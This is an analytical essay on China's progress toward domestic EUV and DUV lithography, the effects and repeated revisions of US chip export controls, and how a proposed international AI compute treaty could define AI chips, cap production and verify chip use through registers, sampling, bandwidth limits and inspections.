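In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese government project had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. According to Overclock3D's *China sidesteps US ban with EUV chipmaking breakthrough*, the team finished it in early 2025 and wants working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The team built the machine with help from former ASML employees, using parts from old ASML machines and others bought second-hand. The prototype produces EUV light but has made no working chips, and the AI Futures Project compares it to the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008.

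China's clearest progress in 2026 has been in DUV. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported in July that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun to manufacture immersion machines. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese production at five machines a year, against 130 for ASML. According to Tom's Hardware, the most advanced Chinese DUV machine, from a firm with links to Huawei, is comparable to a model that ASML designed in 2008.

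In October, Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that China is developing its own EUV machines, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). The start-up Langdao Silex then showed a prototype 15-watt light source and claimed that 90% of its parts were Chinese. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that it is three to five years from mass production, with problems of power and long-term stability still to solve. The light source is also only one part of an EUV machine. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026), Jo interviews experts who doubt that China can develop a viable machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that the announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. Ahn recalls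 a similar stir over a Chinese DUV machine a few years ago, and has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

### Do export controls speed up substitution?

One view is that export controls destroy the chokepoint they rely on, because they give Chinese toolmakers customers. Fabs get more working chips with ASML's machines, and Chinese fabs have long avoided domestic lithography machines. But a toolmaker finds faults in its machines largely by seeing them run in a working fab, as ASML did with TSMC, and an import ban forces Chinese fabs to provide that help by using domestic machines. Chinese makers of etching, deposition and cleaning tools have already seen their sales rise sharply as fabs responded to the controls. SMIC wants to make chips entirely with Chinese equipment, even if quality suffers somewhat, according to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* CSIS's *Breakthroughs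 or Boasts?* notes that China's third state chip fund made equipment a priority after the United States tightened its controls. Developers have also adapted their software. SemiAnalysis gives the example of DeepSeek, which processes many users' requests together and splits the stages of the work between groups of chips.

It is hard to know how much of this would have happened without the US controls. CSIS also points out that China made lithography a national priority before they began. China founded its first lithography company, SMEE, in 2002, but despite more than two decades of state support, SMEE still struggles to deliver production-ready machines for the main steps of chipmaking at 90 nm.

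The opposing view is that the gap in volume will persist, in large part because of export controls. These limit both the number of chips China can make, by restricting HBM and lithography, and the quality of each chip. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so this would be more than three times Huawei's output this year. The think tank overstates its case when it claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. On Epoch AI's figures, that increase would take Huawei well past Nvidia's present output. But nobody expects such an increase, and Epoch AI finds that even if Huawei smuggled in ten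 times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

Both views can be right, since one is about how soon China becomes independent and the other is about how much it can make until then. The evidence for the volume gap is stronger, because analysts can estimate production, but to measure any speed-up they have to guess how China would have developed without controls. Controls will most likely reduce China's output this decade and bring its independence forward by an unknown number of years in the next. The next test may be the MATCH Act, a proposal in the US Congress to block the sales of DUV machines to China that are still legal. China accounted for about 16% of ASML's net sales in the first half of 2026, according to a news report on Euronext. If the DUV sales stopped, Chinese fabs would expand more slowly and have much more reason to make domestic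 machines work.

### When could a second supply chain exist?

The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts for China on ASML's history. In one method, it measures how long the world's industry took to develop a technology and adds that time to the year China began. EUV took 23 years, from 1997 to 2020, so China should reach commercial production in 2038 if its effort began with its 2015 industrial plan, or in 2044 if serious work began only in 2021. In the other method, it matches China's latest prototype, from 2025, to an old ASML machine. ASML took 12 to 14 years to get from its demonstration machines to commercial 5 nm production at TSMC, which would put Chinese commercial production between 2037 and 2039.

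| Milestone | Estimated date | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First working chips from the Shenzhen EUV prototype | 2028 | The project's target |
| Fully Chinese DUV machines, and EUV machines not yet ready for commercial use | 2030 | Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 |
| Large-scale 7 nm production on Chinese DUV machines | 2032 to 2038 | AI Futures Project |
| Viable Chinese EUV machine | After 2036 | Experts in Jo |
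| Large-scale 5 nm production on Chinese EUV machines | 2037 to 2044 | AI Futures Project |

ASML's history alone is a weak basis for a forecast. China could be faster than ASML because it knows which approaches worked and can hire ASML's former staff or steal its secrets. AI may also speed up the engineering, but the AI Futures Project considers the size of that effect a large source of uncertainty, and it can't be estimated from ASML's history. On the other hand, a supply chain is not independent if even one essential input has to come from abroad. Chinese firms have less than 1% of the market for the light-sensitive coatings used in older DUV processes, and have barely begun research on coatings for EUV.

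Huawei also hopes to get around lithography by stacking layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It plans its first AI chip of this kind for 2030 and wants to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. Export controls do not cover most of the tools for bonding the layers. The main obstacle is yield, because if Huawei stacks two chips without testing them first, both have to work for the stack to work. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about half of the stacks of phone chips would work, but only about 1% of the stacks of large AI chips would.

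When a second supply chain will exist therefore depends on how self-sufficient it has to be. China already has one that relies on imported DUV machines. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, it produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, not far below the roughly 20 million that all the world's chip designers had sold in total by the end of 2025. A wholly Chinese supply chain is plausible at 7 nm in the early to mid-2030s, and with EUV in the late 2030s or later.

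### Denial weakens before inspection does

Once China can make its own machines, memory and chips, the states that host ASML, TSMC and the HBM makers can no longer limit its supply by blocking exports. Inspectors could still count its fabs, though. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can build a covert fab for leading AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex, and they expect this to hold for the coming years. The same should be true in China. A chipmaker without EUV may even be easier to find, since it needs more wafers for the same computing power and more exposures per wafer. Small covert fabs could become feasible if the amount of compute that counts as dangerous falls far enough, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden data centres to become a problem first.

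The study of Horinger shows some of what outsiders can learn without entering a site. Cottier and Bye measured the cooling equipment on the roofs and used coloured streaks in the satellite images to tell which fans were turning. They could identify the buildings dense enough for AI chips, but their 90% confidence interval for the computing power inside runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors would therefore have to go in to enforce a cap.

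A second supply chain would also remove an independent check. Today ASML and customs offices have records of the lithography machines that enter China, and inspectors could compare those records with the machines they find in fabs. For machines made in China, inspectors would have only records from Chinese firms and the Chinese government. The Shenzhen prototype existed for most of a year before the press reported it. A single machine in a laboratory is much easier to hide than a fab, but if inspectors missed a factory that makes lithography machines, they would not know how many fabs to look for.

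The larger change is that inspection requires the consent of the inspected country. While the chokepoints last, the countries that control them can restrict China's supply without its agreement. After that, a limit on world production would need China as a member.

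## Does AI hardware change slowly enough for a treaty to define it?

The case for anchoring a limit to hardware assumes that hardware changes slowly, at least compared with models and algorithms. This is true of the factories. EUV lithography took 23 years to reach commercial production, a fab takes years to build, and the firms at the main chokepoints have barely changed in a decade. But chips change much faster, and most of today's rules define the chip.

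### How fast chips change

AI chips get about 35% faster each year, judging by Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (2024). Computing power per dollar grows faster, by 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), or a doubling every 1.7 years, according to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*. Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* reports a similar pace between 2006 and 2021, with a doubling about every two years. The total computing power sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year because buyers also spend more, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

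If computing power per dollar kept growing by 49% a year, it would increase about 54-fold in ten years. The 16 H100s that the draft international agreement would leave unmonitored cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that rate, the same computing power would cost about $9,000 in 2035, and a limit meant for small data centres would begin to apply to expensive desktop computers. An agreement that restricted chipmaking would presumably slow the trend, though nobody knows by how much.

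A treaty that simply counted chips would become too permissive as chips improved. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, has roughly 200 times the computing power of its P100, from 2016, at 5.5 times the price. A country could therefore have multiplied its computing power roughly 200-fold by replacing its chips without adding any. A fixed annual adjustment would not fit well either, because chips improve unevenly. Epoch AI finds that computing power per dollar rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300.

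Chips also change in ways that a single performance figure doesn't capture. Developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16, 8 and now sometimes 4 bits, because AI models still work with rough arithmetic and chips process short numbers faster. The GB300 is no faster than the GB200 with 8-bit numbers but 50% faster with 4-bit numbers, so the two count as equal if H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit operations.

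Memory speed can matter more than arithmetic speed. When a chatbot writes an answer, its chips spend much of their time fetching the model's weights, so faster memory speeds up the answer even if the chips calculate no faster. Some companies now build chips only for inference, which means running finished models, and a few have dropped HBM altogether. Groq's chip has built-in memory that can move about 150 terabytes a second, but a rule based on the speed of separate memory would score it at zero. Taalas wires a single model into the chip's circuits. Such a chip cannot train anything, and negotiators would have to decide whether it counts as an AI chip.

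Chip design may speed up further. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said in 2026 that adapting the company's library of standard circuits to a new manufacturing process used to take eight people about ten months, and that an AI tool running on one chip now does it overnight.

### Six revisions in four years

The United States has been trying out definitions of an AI chip since October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created a category called 3A090. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, wanted to keep advanced chips away from China's armed forces, weapons designers and surveillance agencies. A chip fell into the category only if it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips and scored at least 4,800 on a scale that multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each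 number. Nvidia's A100 narrowly met both limits, with a connection speed of exactly 600 gigabytes a second and a score of 4,992.

Because a chip had to exceed both limits to be restricted, Nvidia only needed to get below one. About a month later it announced the A800, an A100 with the same computing speed but with its connections to other chips slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, a similarly modified H100, followed in 2023. The slower connections made large clusters somewhat less efficient for Chinese developers, but DeepSeek still trained its V3 model on H800s.

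The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the connection test. It kept the score, now called total processing performance (TPP), and added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in mm²

The density threshold stops designers from avoiding the rule by splitting a powerful chip into smaller ones. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000 and an area of 814 mm², so its density is almost 20. A chip a quarter of that size would have a TPP of about 4,000, below the main limit of 4,800, but the same density. The new rule would still cover it, because it also applies to any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

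Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was just under another of the new limits, 2,400. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory, which suits it to inference. According to Epoch AI's figures, customers spent about $18 billion on H20s in 2024 and 2025, even though the H20 provided only about a third as much computing power per dollar as the H100. Part of the demand came from buyers who could not legally get anything better, but part came from the chip's fast memory, which TPP does not measure. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip with comparable memory or connection speed. Some months later, the government allowed sales to resume.

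Leaving out corrections and letters to single companies, the bureau has revised the chip controls six times.

| Date | Change | Gap it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Drops connection speed; adds performance density | The A800 and H800, and the risk of splitting chips |
| December 2024 | Adds HBM, defined by its speed per mm² | Chinese firms could buy the memory for their own AI chips |
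| January 2025 (foundry rule) | Presumes that an advanced logic chip is an AI chip until someone shows otherwise | Fabs could not tell what a customer's chip was for |
| January 2025 (AI Diffusion Rule) | Licences worldwide, with caps on total TPP for many countries | Chips reaching China through other countries |
| January 2026 | Allows case-by-case approval below limits on TPP and memory speed | None; the government chose to allow more sales |
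| November 2026 | Limits the total TPP that data centres provide to Chinese companies | Remote use of chips abroad |

The government never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded most of it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) responds to Nvidia's tactic. It sets the limits at a TPP of 21,000 and a memory speed of 6,500 gigabytes a second, high enough to include Nvidia's H200, but it covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule. A new chip does not qualify however slow it is, so a company cannot design one to fit just under the line. Exporters must also explain any change to a model's specifications since its launch, and an independent US laboratory must test samples. A treaty could freeze a list of permitted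 chips in the same way, but the parties would have to negotiate over every later product.

In November the Bureau of Industry and Security moved from limits on single chips to limits on combined computing power. It did so because companies could get around the export rules by renting chips in third countries, according to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the limit at a combined TPP of 12 million for one data centre or several linked ones. That is about 750 H100s or 325 of Google's faster TPUv7 chips.

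Most of the repairs dealt with companies that got around the wording by designing, shipping or renting hardware in ways it didn't cover. Few were needed because technology had outgrown a numerical threshold. A treaty would give chip designers the same incentive to get around its wording, and its members would probably respond more slowly than a single government. When companies asked for more time to adapt to new rules, the bureau replied in 2023 that a six-month delay to the original controls would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. A year of public debate over a treaty amendment would likewise give everyone a year to prepare for it.

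The comparison is limited because the United States wanted to sell as many chips as it safely could. It therefore drew its lines close to the best products on the market, where a small redesign can move a chip across them. A treaty whose members cared less about sales could draw its lines further away.

### MTOPS, a limit that ordinary computers overtook

Before AI chips, the United States controlled exports of supercomputers by their speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, trace the limit from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to 1,500 in 1994 and, for countries such as China and Russia, to 190,000 in 2002. The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in ten years, an average of one doubling a year. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the speed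 that defined a supercomputer in 1992. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), one of the rules that raised the limits, cites "continuing technological advancement" as its reason.

How long a limit lasts depends on the margin above ordinary products:

years until overtaken = doubling time × log₂(limit ÷ speed of the best ordinary product)

In August 2000 the government set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS because it expected computers of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months. A margin that small lasts about six weeks if performance doubles every year, and the government raised the limit again in January 2001. AI chips now have a doubling time of 2.3 years, so a tenfold margin would last more than seven years, but it would also exempt everything below the limit.

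*System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, criticized the system. Anyone could link uncontrolled computers into a cluster, and clusters of ordinary parts had already reached 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit. The government also based the limits on the market rather than the danger. A study for the government had found 172 military uses for computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the president's justification for the new limit discussed only 22 of them. Twenty-six years later, November's rule on linked data centres addresses the same problem of clusters.

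The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinate export controls, replaced MTOPS with a better metric only in December 2005, although a Stanford study had called it a poor measure in 1995. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the new metric counts only calculations with numbers of at least 64 bits, because cheap processors had become good at shorter ones, which could as much as double their scores. The formula then multiplies the result by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for others. Members have since had to raise the limit under the new metric too, as Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* record.

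The 2006 measure excludes calculations on numbers shorter than 64 bits. That made sense for simulating nuclear weapons, but it makes the measure useless for AI, which runs on those shorter numbers. Nvidia has cut the GB300's 64-bit speed to less than a twentieth of the H100's, so the measure would rate the GB300 as much weaker than the H100, even though it is newer and far more powerful for AI.

Officials had also considered counting processors, but the bureau rejected that option because of problems of definition. GAO found that experts did not agree on what a processor was. Defining one would be no easier today, since a GB200 contains two large pieces of silicon that work as one chip, and the company Cerebras sells a single chip the size of a whole wafer.

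The history of the MTOPS limits is less discouraging for a safety treaty than it looks. The government raised the limits largely to protect American sales, and a computer that could help design a weapon in 1992 could still do so in 2002. Treaty members could keep a limit in place even after ordinary computers exceeded it, but they would then have to monitor a growing number of these machines or stop ordinary computers from getting faster.

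### SALT I and the multiplying warheads

Arms control offers a precedent for limiting something easy to count. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Interim Agreement, part of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). It froze the number of long-range missile launchers (silos on land and tubes on submarines) because satellites could see silos and submarines under construction. It did not limit warheads, and Article IV allowed both sides to modernise and replace their missiles.

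By then the United States was already deploying MIRVs, multiple warheads that separate from one missile and fly to different targets. It later put the Minuteman III, which carried three warheads, into 550 of its silos, raising the number of warheads they could deliver from 550 to 1,650 without adding a launcher. The Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVs from the mid-1970s. Both governments largely kept to the limit on launchers while the number of warheads grew by thousands.

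The two sides also did not agree on how to define a "heavy" missile, a class the agreement restricted. The Soviet Union did not accept the definition the United States issued, and later put the much larger SS-19 into silos built for a light missile.

Later treaties came closer to limiting warheads themselves. SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified, counted every missile of a type that had flown with MIRVs as carrying them, so nobody had to look inside. START I, in 1991, limited warheads directly and allowed on-site inspections. Counting AI chips resembles counting launchers, and the H100-equivalent, which adjusts for each chip's computing power, is an attempt at something closer to counting warheads. The Interim Agreement also had a term of only five years, which forced both sides to return to negotiations. At Epoch AI's rate, computing power per dollar would grow about sevenfold in five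 years.

### Defining the factory instead of the chip

One response is to regulate production instead of chip performance. A treaty could cap the number of lithography machines, advanced fabs, or wafers entering those fabs. Designers could then change number formats or connection speeds without affecting what inspectors count.

American rules give some support to this idea. Since October 2022, the controls on chipmaking have treated a logic process as advanced if it belongs to the 16/14 nm generation or later, or uses non-planar transistors. The bureau kept that definition in its revisions from 2023 to 2025, while it rewrote the definition of an AI chip. But it did change other production rules, revising its list of controlled machines in October 2023 and replacing its definition of advanced memory in December 2024.

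A limit on silicon would also have offset much of the recent jump in chip speed. Nvidia made the H100 and the Blackwell chips with versions of the same TSMC process. A GB200 performs about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 but uses about twice as much silicon, so the gain per square millimetre is only about 25%. Measured in TPP with the GB300's 4-bit numbers, that gain is nearly twofold. If a treaty also froze the manufacturing process, designers would have to get all further gains from the same number of transistors. Without such a freeze, each wafer would carry more computing power every few years, much as missile launchers came to carry more warheads. Members could then adapt SALT II's counting rule and count every wafer as if it held the best AI chips anyone had made on that process.

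A production cap on all advanced wafers would also restrict phone and laptop processors, while a cap on wafers for AI would run into the difficulty of defining an AI chip. The foundry rule in the table is a compromise, since it requires a company that says its chip is harmless to prove it. The rule has already needed tightening, and according to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule gives some chip designers fewer ways to overcome the presumption.

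Counting wafers would also miss small numbers of chips. A standard wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of an H100, so the 16 that the draft agreement would leave unmonitored are about a quarter of one wafer. A large fab processes tens of thousands of wafers a month, and no wafer count could show where a quarter of one had gone. Production limits work for capping the world's total computing power, but to stop one group from gathering too many chips, a treaty still needs a definition of the chip that its members keep up to date.

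## How would a limit on chips and fabs be written and checked?

Koopmanschap and Barten split the enforcement of a chip limit into three problems: keeping newly made chips inside the monitored system, finding the chips that already exist, and preventing forbidden work at monitored sites. If inspectors can keep track of new chips, they need to search for existing ones only once, when the agreement starts, because no more can reach a hidden site after that. The search is still the part most likely to fail, since a small site looks like any other building.

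Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that most of the detail concerns chips already under monitoring. Seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a register of chip locations, but only three list fab inspections and only two would cap production. One of those two is the draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote in November 2025 for a coalition led by the United States and China.

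### From the fab to the register

The drafters would start monitoring at the plants that make logic chips and HBM, then continue through testing, packaging and assembly into servers. There are few places to watch, because most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process, which the drafters believe only two or three plants support. Inspectors could recognise the chips by their large memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices, at least until designs change. Taiwan's disputed status would make signing difficult, so the drafters suggest an arrangement like the one it has for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

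Arms control offers an imperfect model for monitoring factories. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned most American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, inspectors stood at the gates of former missile plants and could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, any vehicle big enough to carry a missile. An AI chip fits in a pocket, so inspectors would have to count chips inside the fab.

A fab can hide chips from a wafer count by understating its yield, which only the fab knows. Suppose it processes 1,000 wafers with room for 60 AI chips each. If it reports that 50% of the 60,000 chips work when 55% do, 3,000 good chips go unreported. Counting memory and packaging as well makes this harder. If each chip needs six stacks of HBM, the fab would also have to divert 18,000 stacks from a different company and find a packaging plant willing to join them to the chips off the record. The memory count doesn't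 help with chips made without HBM, such as about half of Huawei's.

The draft agreement treats a broken or defective chip as a working one until the coalition's technical body certifies its destruction. If inspectors applied this rule inside the fab, it would deal with falsely reported yields, because the fab would have to account for all 60,000 chips whatever its yield.

Each member would have 120 days to list its clusters in a register, giving the location, type and number of chips, any serial numbers, and how the chips are linked. It would then update the register every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move. For a shipment abroad, the sender and receiver would also have to agree on the route and on who holds the chips at each stage.

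Inspectors can compare a register with the actual chips by checking a random sample:

chance of finding a false entry = 1 − (1 − share of entries that are false)^(number checked)

If 1% of the entries at a site are false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one, almost regardless of the site's size. But if only 16 chips are missing from a site of 100,000, the same 300 checks have less than a 5% chance of finding a discrepancy. Because sampling is likely to miss small diversions, inspectors would have to rely mainly on the seals and custody records to guard against them.

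None of these steps needs new technology. The IAEA already has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Where tracking is not possible, the draft agreement would halt production until it is. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is enough to solve the problem of new chips today, because so few plants would have to stop. But they assess only technical feasibility, not whether companies would tolerate the inspections or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

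### Stricter rules for equipment than for chips

The draft agreement presumes approval for sales of AI chips between members but not for sales of chipmaking equipment, because a country that left the agreement could keep making chips with the equipment for years. Any sale of equipment would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, the coalition's governing body, which would begin with only the United States and China. The council would consider whether the buyer might pass the equipment on or leave the agreement. The draft presumes denial for sales of either chips or equipment to buyers outside the coalition.

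This rule has no effect on machines that a country builds for itself, as China is trying to do. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking equipment as well as chips, which in China's case would mean inspecting the toolmakers.

The council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year, allowing for replacements and modest growth. Even a generous cap would be a drastic change. If the parties had frozen the world's stock at the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, and chips last five years, replacements would come to 4 million a year, while Nvidia alone is making about 23 million in 2026.

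### Checking what the chips do

Once chips are in the register, inspectors have to check how they are used. The draft agreement would first consolidate all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Consolidation would also make it easier to switch all the chips off. Of the eight proposals, only this one requires it.

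Chips at these sites could keep running old models, so inspectors would mainly have to tell inference from training. The simplest test is how much data passes between chips. In training, chips constantly exchange corrections to the model, whereas a rack of chips answering users' questions sends out little more than text. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* proposes putting devices on each rack's cables to verify that traffic stays below about 100 kilobytes a second. The limit is based on Google's usage of 480 trillion tokens a month on roughly 3 million H100-equivalents, which is about 6,000 tokens, or 20 kilobytes, a second for a rack of 100.

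At 100 kilobytes a second, a rack would need almost four months to send one full update for a model with a trillion one-byte parameters. A developer could compress the updates a hundredfold, but each would still take more than a day, and a thousand would take more than three years. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips in which bandwidth limits separated training from inference. The engineering firm Amodo has built a prototype of the limiting device. However, a limit this tight would rule out services that handle video, and it would not stop a site from generating practice answers that somebody then uses to train a model elsewhere.

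Inspectors could instead check what the chips compute. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes how they might do so without seeing trade secrets or customers' data. Taps on the network cables record what goes into and out of the chips. The owner keeps the records and gives the inspectors only hashes, short codes that would no longer match if the owner later altered a record. The inspectors pick records at random, and the owner has to enter them into a secure system that repeats the calculation and reports only whether the results match. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on the same scheme, adds defences such as wiping the chips' memory and repeating calculations on several different machines.

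Training takes a great many separate calculations, so the sampling formula lets inspectors check only a small fraction of them. If an owner falsifies 5,000 records and inspectors check one in every thousand, they will catch at least one more than 99% of the time. Even if repeating a calculation took ten times as much computing power as the original, checking one in a thousand would use only about 1% of the site's capacity.

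How accurate a check needs to be depends on its purpose. Larsen and Dean argue that extra auditing could keep the error in a company's account of its own computing to about 6%. That is accurate enough to show whether the company has moved most of its chips away from research, but it could miss a banned training run. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, 6% is 60,000 chips, which in a year could perform more than 700 times the 10^24 FLOP at which the draft agreement bans training.

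For this reason most designs combine several checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six largely independent layers, including features on the chips, network taps, analog sensors and checks on personnel. If three independent checks each missed a violation 30% of the time, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time. But an owner who controls the building may be able to defeat several checks at once. The draft agreement also gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites such as military data centres, where a government would have the best chance of hiding a violation.

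### What is ready, and what happens until the rest is

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that checks on data centres were possible within a few years, with a serious effort. The checks would require special-purpose hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, where the two sides could run computations without revealing secrets. Features built into the chips may take longer. The international agreement's drafters cite an estimate that developing versions able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years, and installing them would take more time.

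Work on verification has started on a small scale. Amodo is building a pilot system that repeats calculations from a single rack of Nvidia H200s, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The start-up Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers so that a government-funded team can attack it and publish the results, including failures. A fully verifiable data centre is still only a proposal, and the think tank IFP recommends that the United States coordinate its construction. The United States and China also both have to trust the equipment. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) find in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that arrangements acceptable to both countries will need more research and testing.

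Until tools for checking workloads are ready, the fallback is to cut the power. Under the draft agreement, chips must stay off if inspectors can't verify their use, and inspectors must keep confirming that they are off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as reliable, since an operator can cut the power to a whole site from a single point. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better tools would let them start again. Governments could therefore enforce a limit without workload checks, but only by taking away the AI services that people already use.

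Checking inference is harder than checking for training, because an existing model can do AI research, and from outside the building that looks much like any other inference. In August 2025 the drafters judged that models at the time were not obviously good enough at research for this to matter much. AI now does part of the research at the leading companies, so an agreement signed today would need a way to monitor what models are asked to do. The drafters did not know how difficult that would be.

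### The numbers in the draft agreement

The draft agreement requires approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP and forbids those above 10^24, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. For models that existed when the agreement began, it forbids further training above 10^23 FLOP.

Developers who need approval would have to submit their code, data and an estimate of total compute before starting a run. American and Chinese on-site inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only techniques from an approved list. The agreement counts each operation the same regardless of numerical precision, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers does not give a developer a bigger allowance.

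The drafters describe their numbers as guesses, but they give reasons for them. Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, so they set the ban below the level they thought dangerous, leaving a margin for better algorithms. The ban would have made it illegal to train DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They set a lower limit for existing models because, by mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and published the weights of many of them. A treaty can't recall published weights, so the lower limit is meant to keep people from improving those models much.

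The rule on clusters supports the rules on training. A cluster counts if its chips together exceed 16 H100s in computing speed or memory (1,280 gigabytes). This avoids the need to define an AI chip exactly. It also covers chips like Nvidia's H20, which is slow at arithmetic but has 96 gigabytes of memory. More than 100 H20s would fit under the limit on speed, but 14 exceed the limit on memory.

An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP at 16-bit speed and 40% utilisation, or two years on the drafters' assumptions of 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation. Either is long enough to discourage most people from training a forbidden model from scratch. But the same chips could put 10^23 FLOP into further training of an existing model in six months on the slower assumptions, or about ten weeks on the faster ones. The cap on clusters therefore does much less to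 enforce the limit on improving published models, the limit small groups have the most reason to break.

The drafters mention a smaller cluster of eight H100s as a possibility, but they settled on 16 because few individuals own that many and because smaller clusters are harder to find.

### Why the proposed bans differ a thousandfold

Three other proposals among the eight set their own thresholds: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table uses the figures that Koopmanschap and Barten collected, with computing speeds converted into H100 equivalents. The third column assumes 40% utilisation at 16-bit speed.

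| Proposal | Ban on training above | H100s needed to reach the ban in a year | Approval or licence for training above | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft international agreement | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for existing models) | 80 | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 800 | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 80,000 | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 100 H100s, ban above 10,000 |
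| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 80,000 | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 1,000 H100s, ban above 100,000 |

Much of the gap comes from how each proposal would treat models just short of the ban. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The draft agreement and Al Ramiah and colleagues would forbid a model of that size, while Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would require a licence for it. The draft agreement is meant to stop the most advanced models from improving. Licensing lets development continue under supervision, so it needs room between the threshold for supervision and the threshold for a ban.

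The margin for better algorithms accounts for some of the rest of the gap. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, as the international agreement assumes, a factor of a thousand equals about six years of progress. Starting a ban at 10^27 FLOP is therefore suitable only if the parties lower it regularly, as Aguirre proposes. A ban at 10^24 FLOP includes some of that margin from the start.

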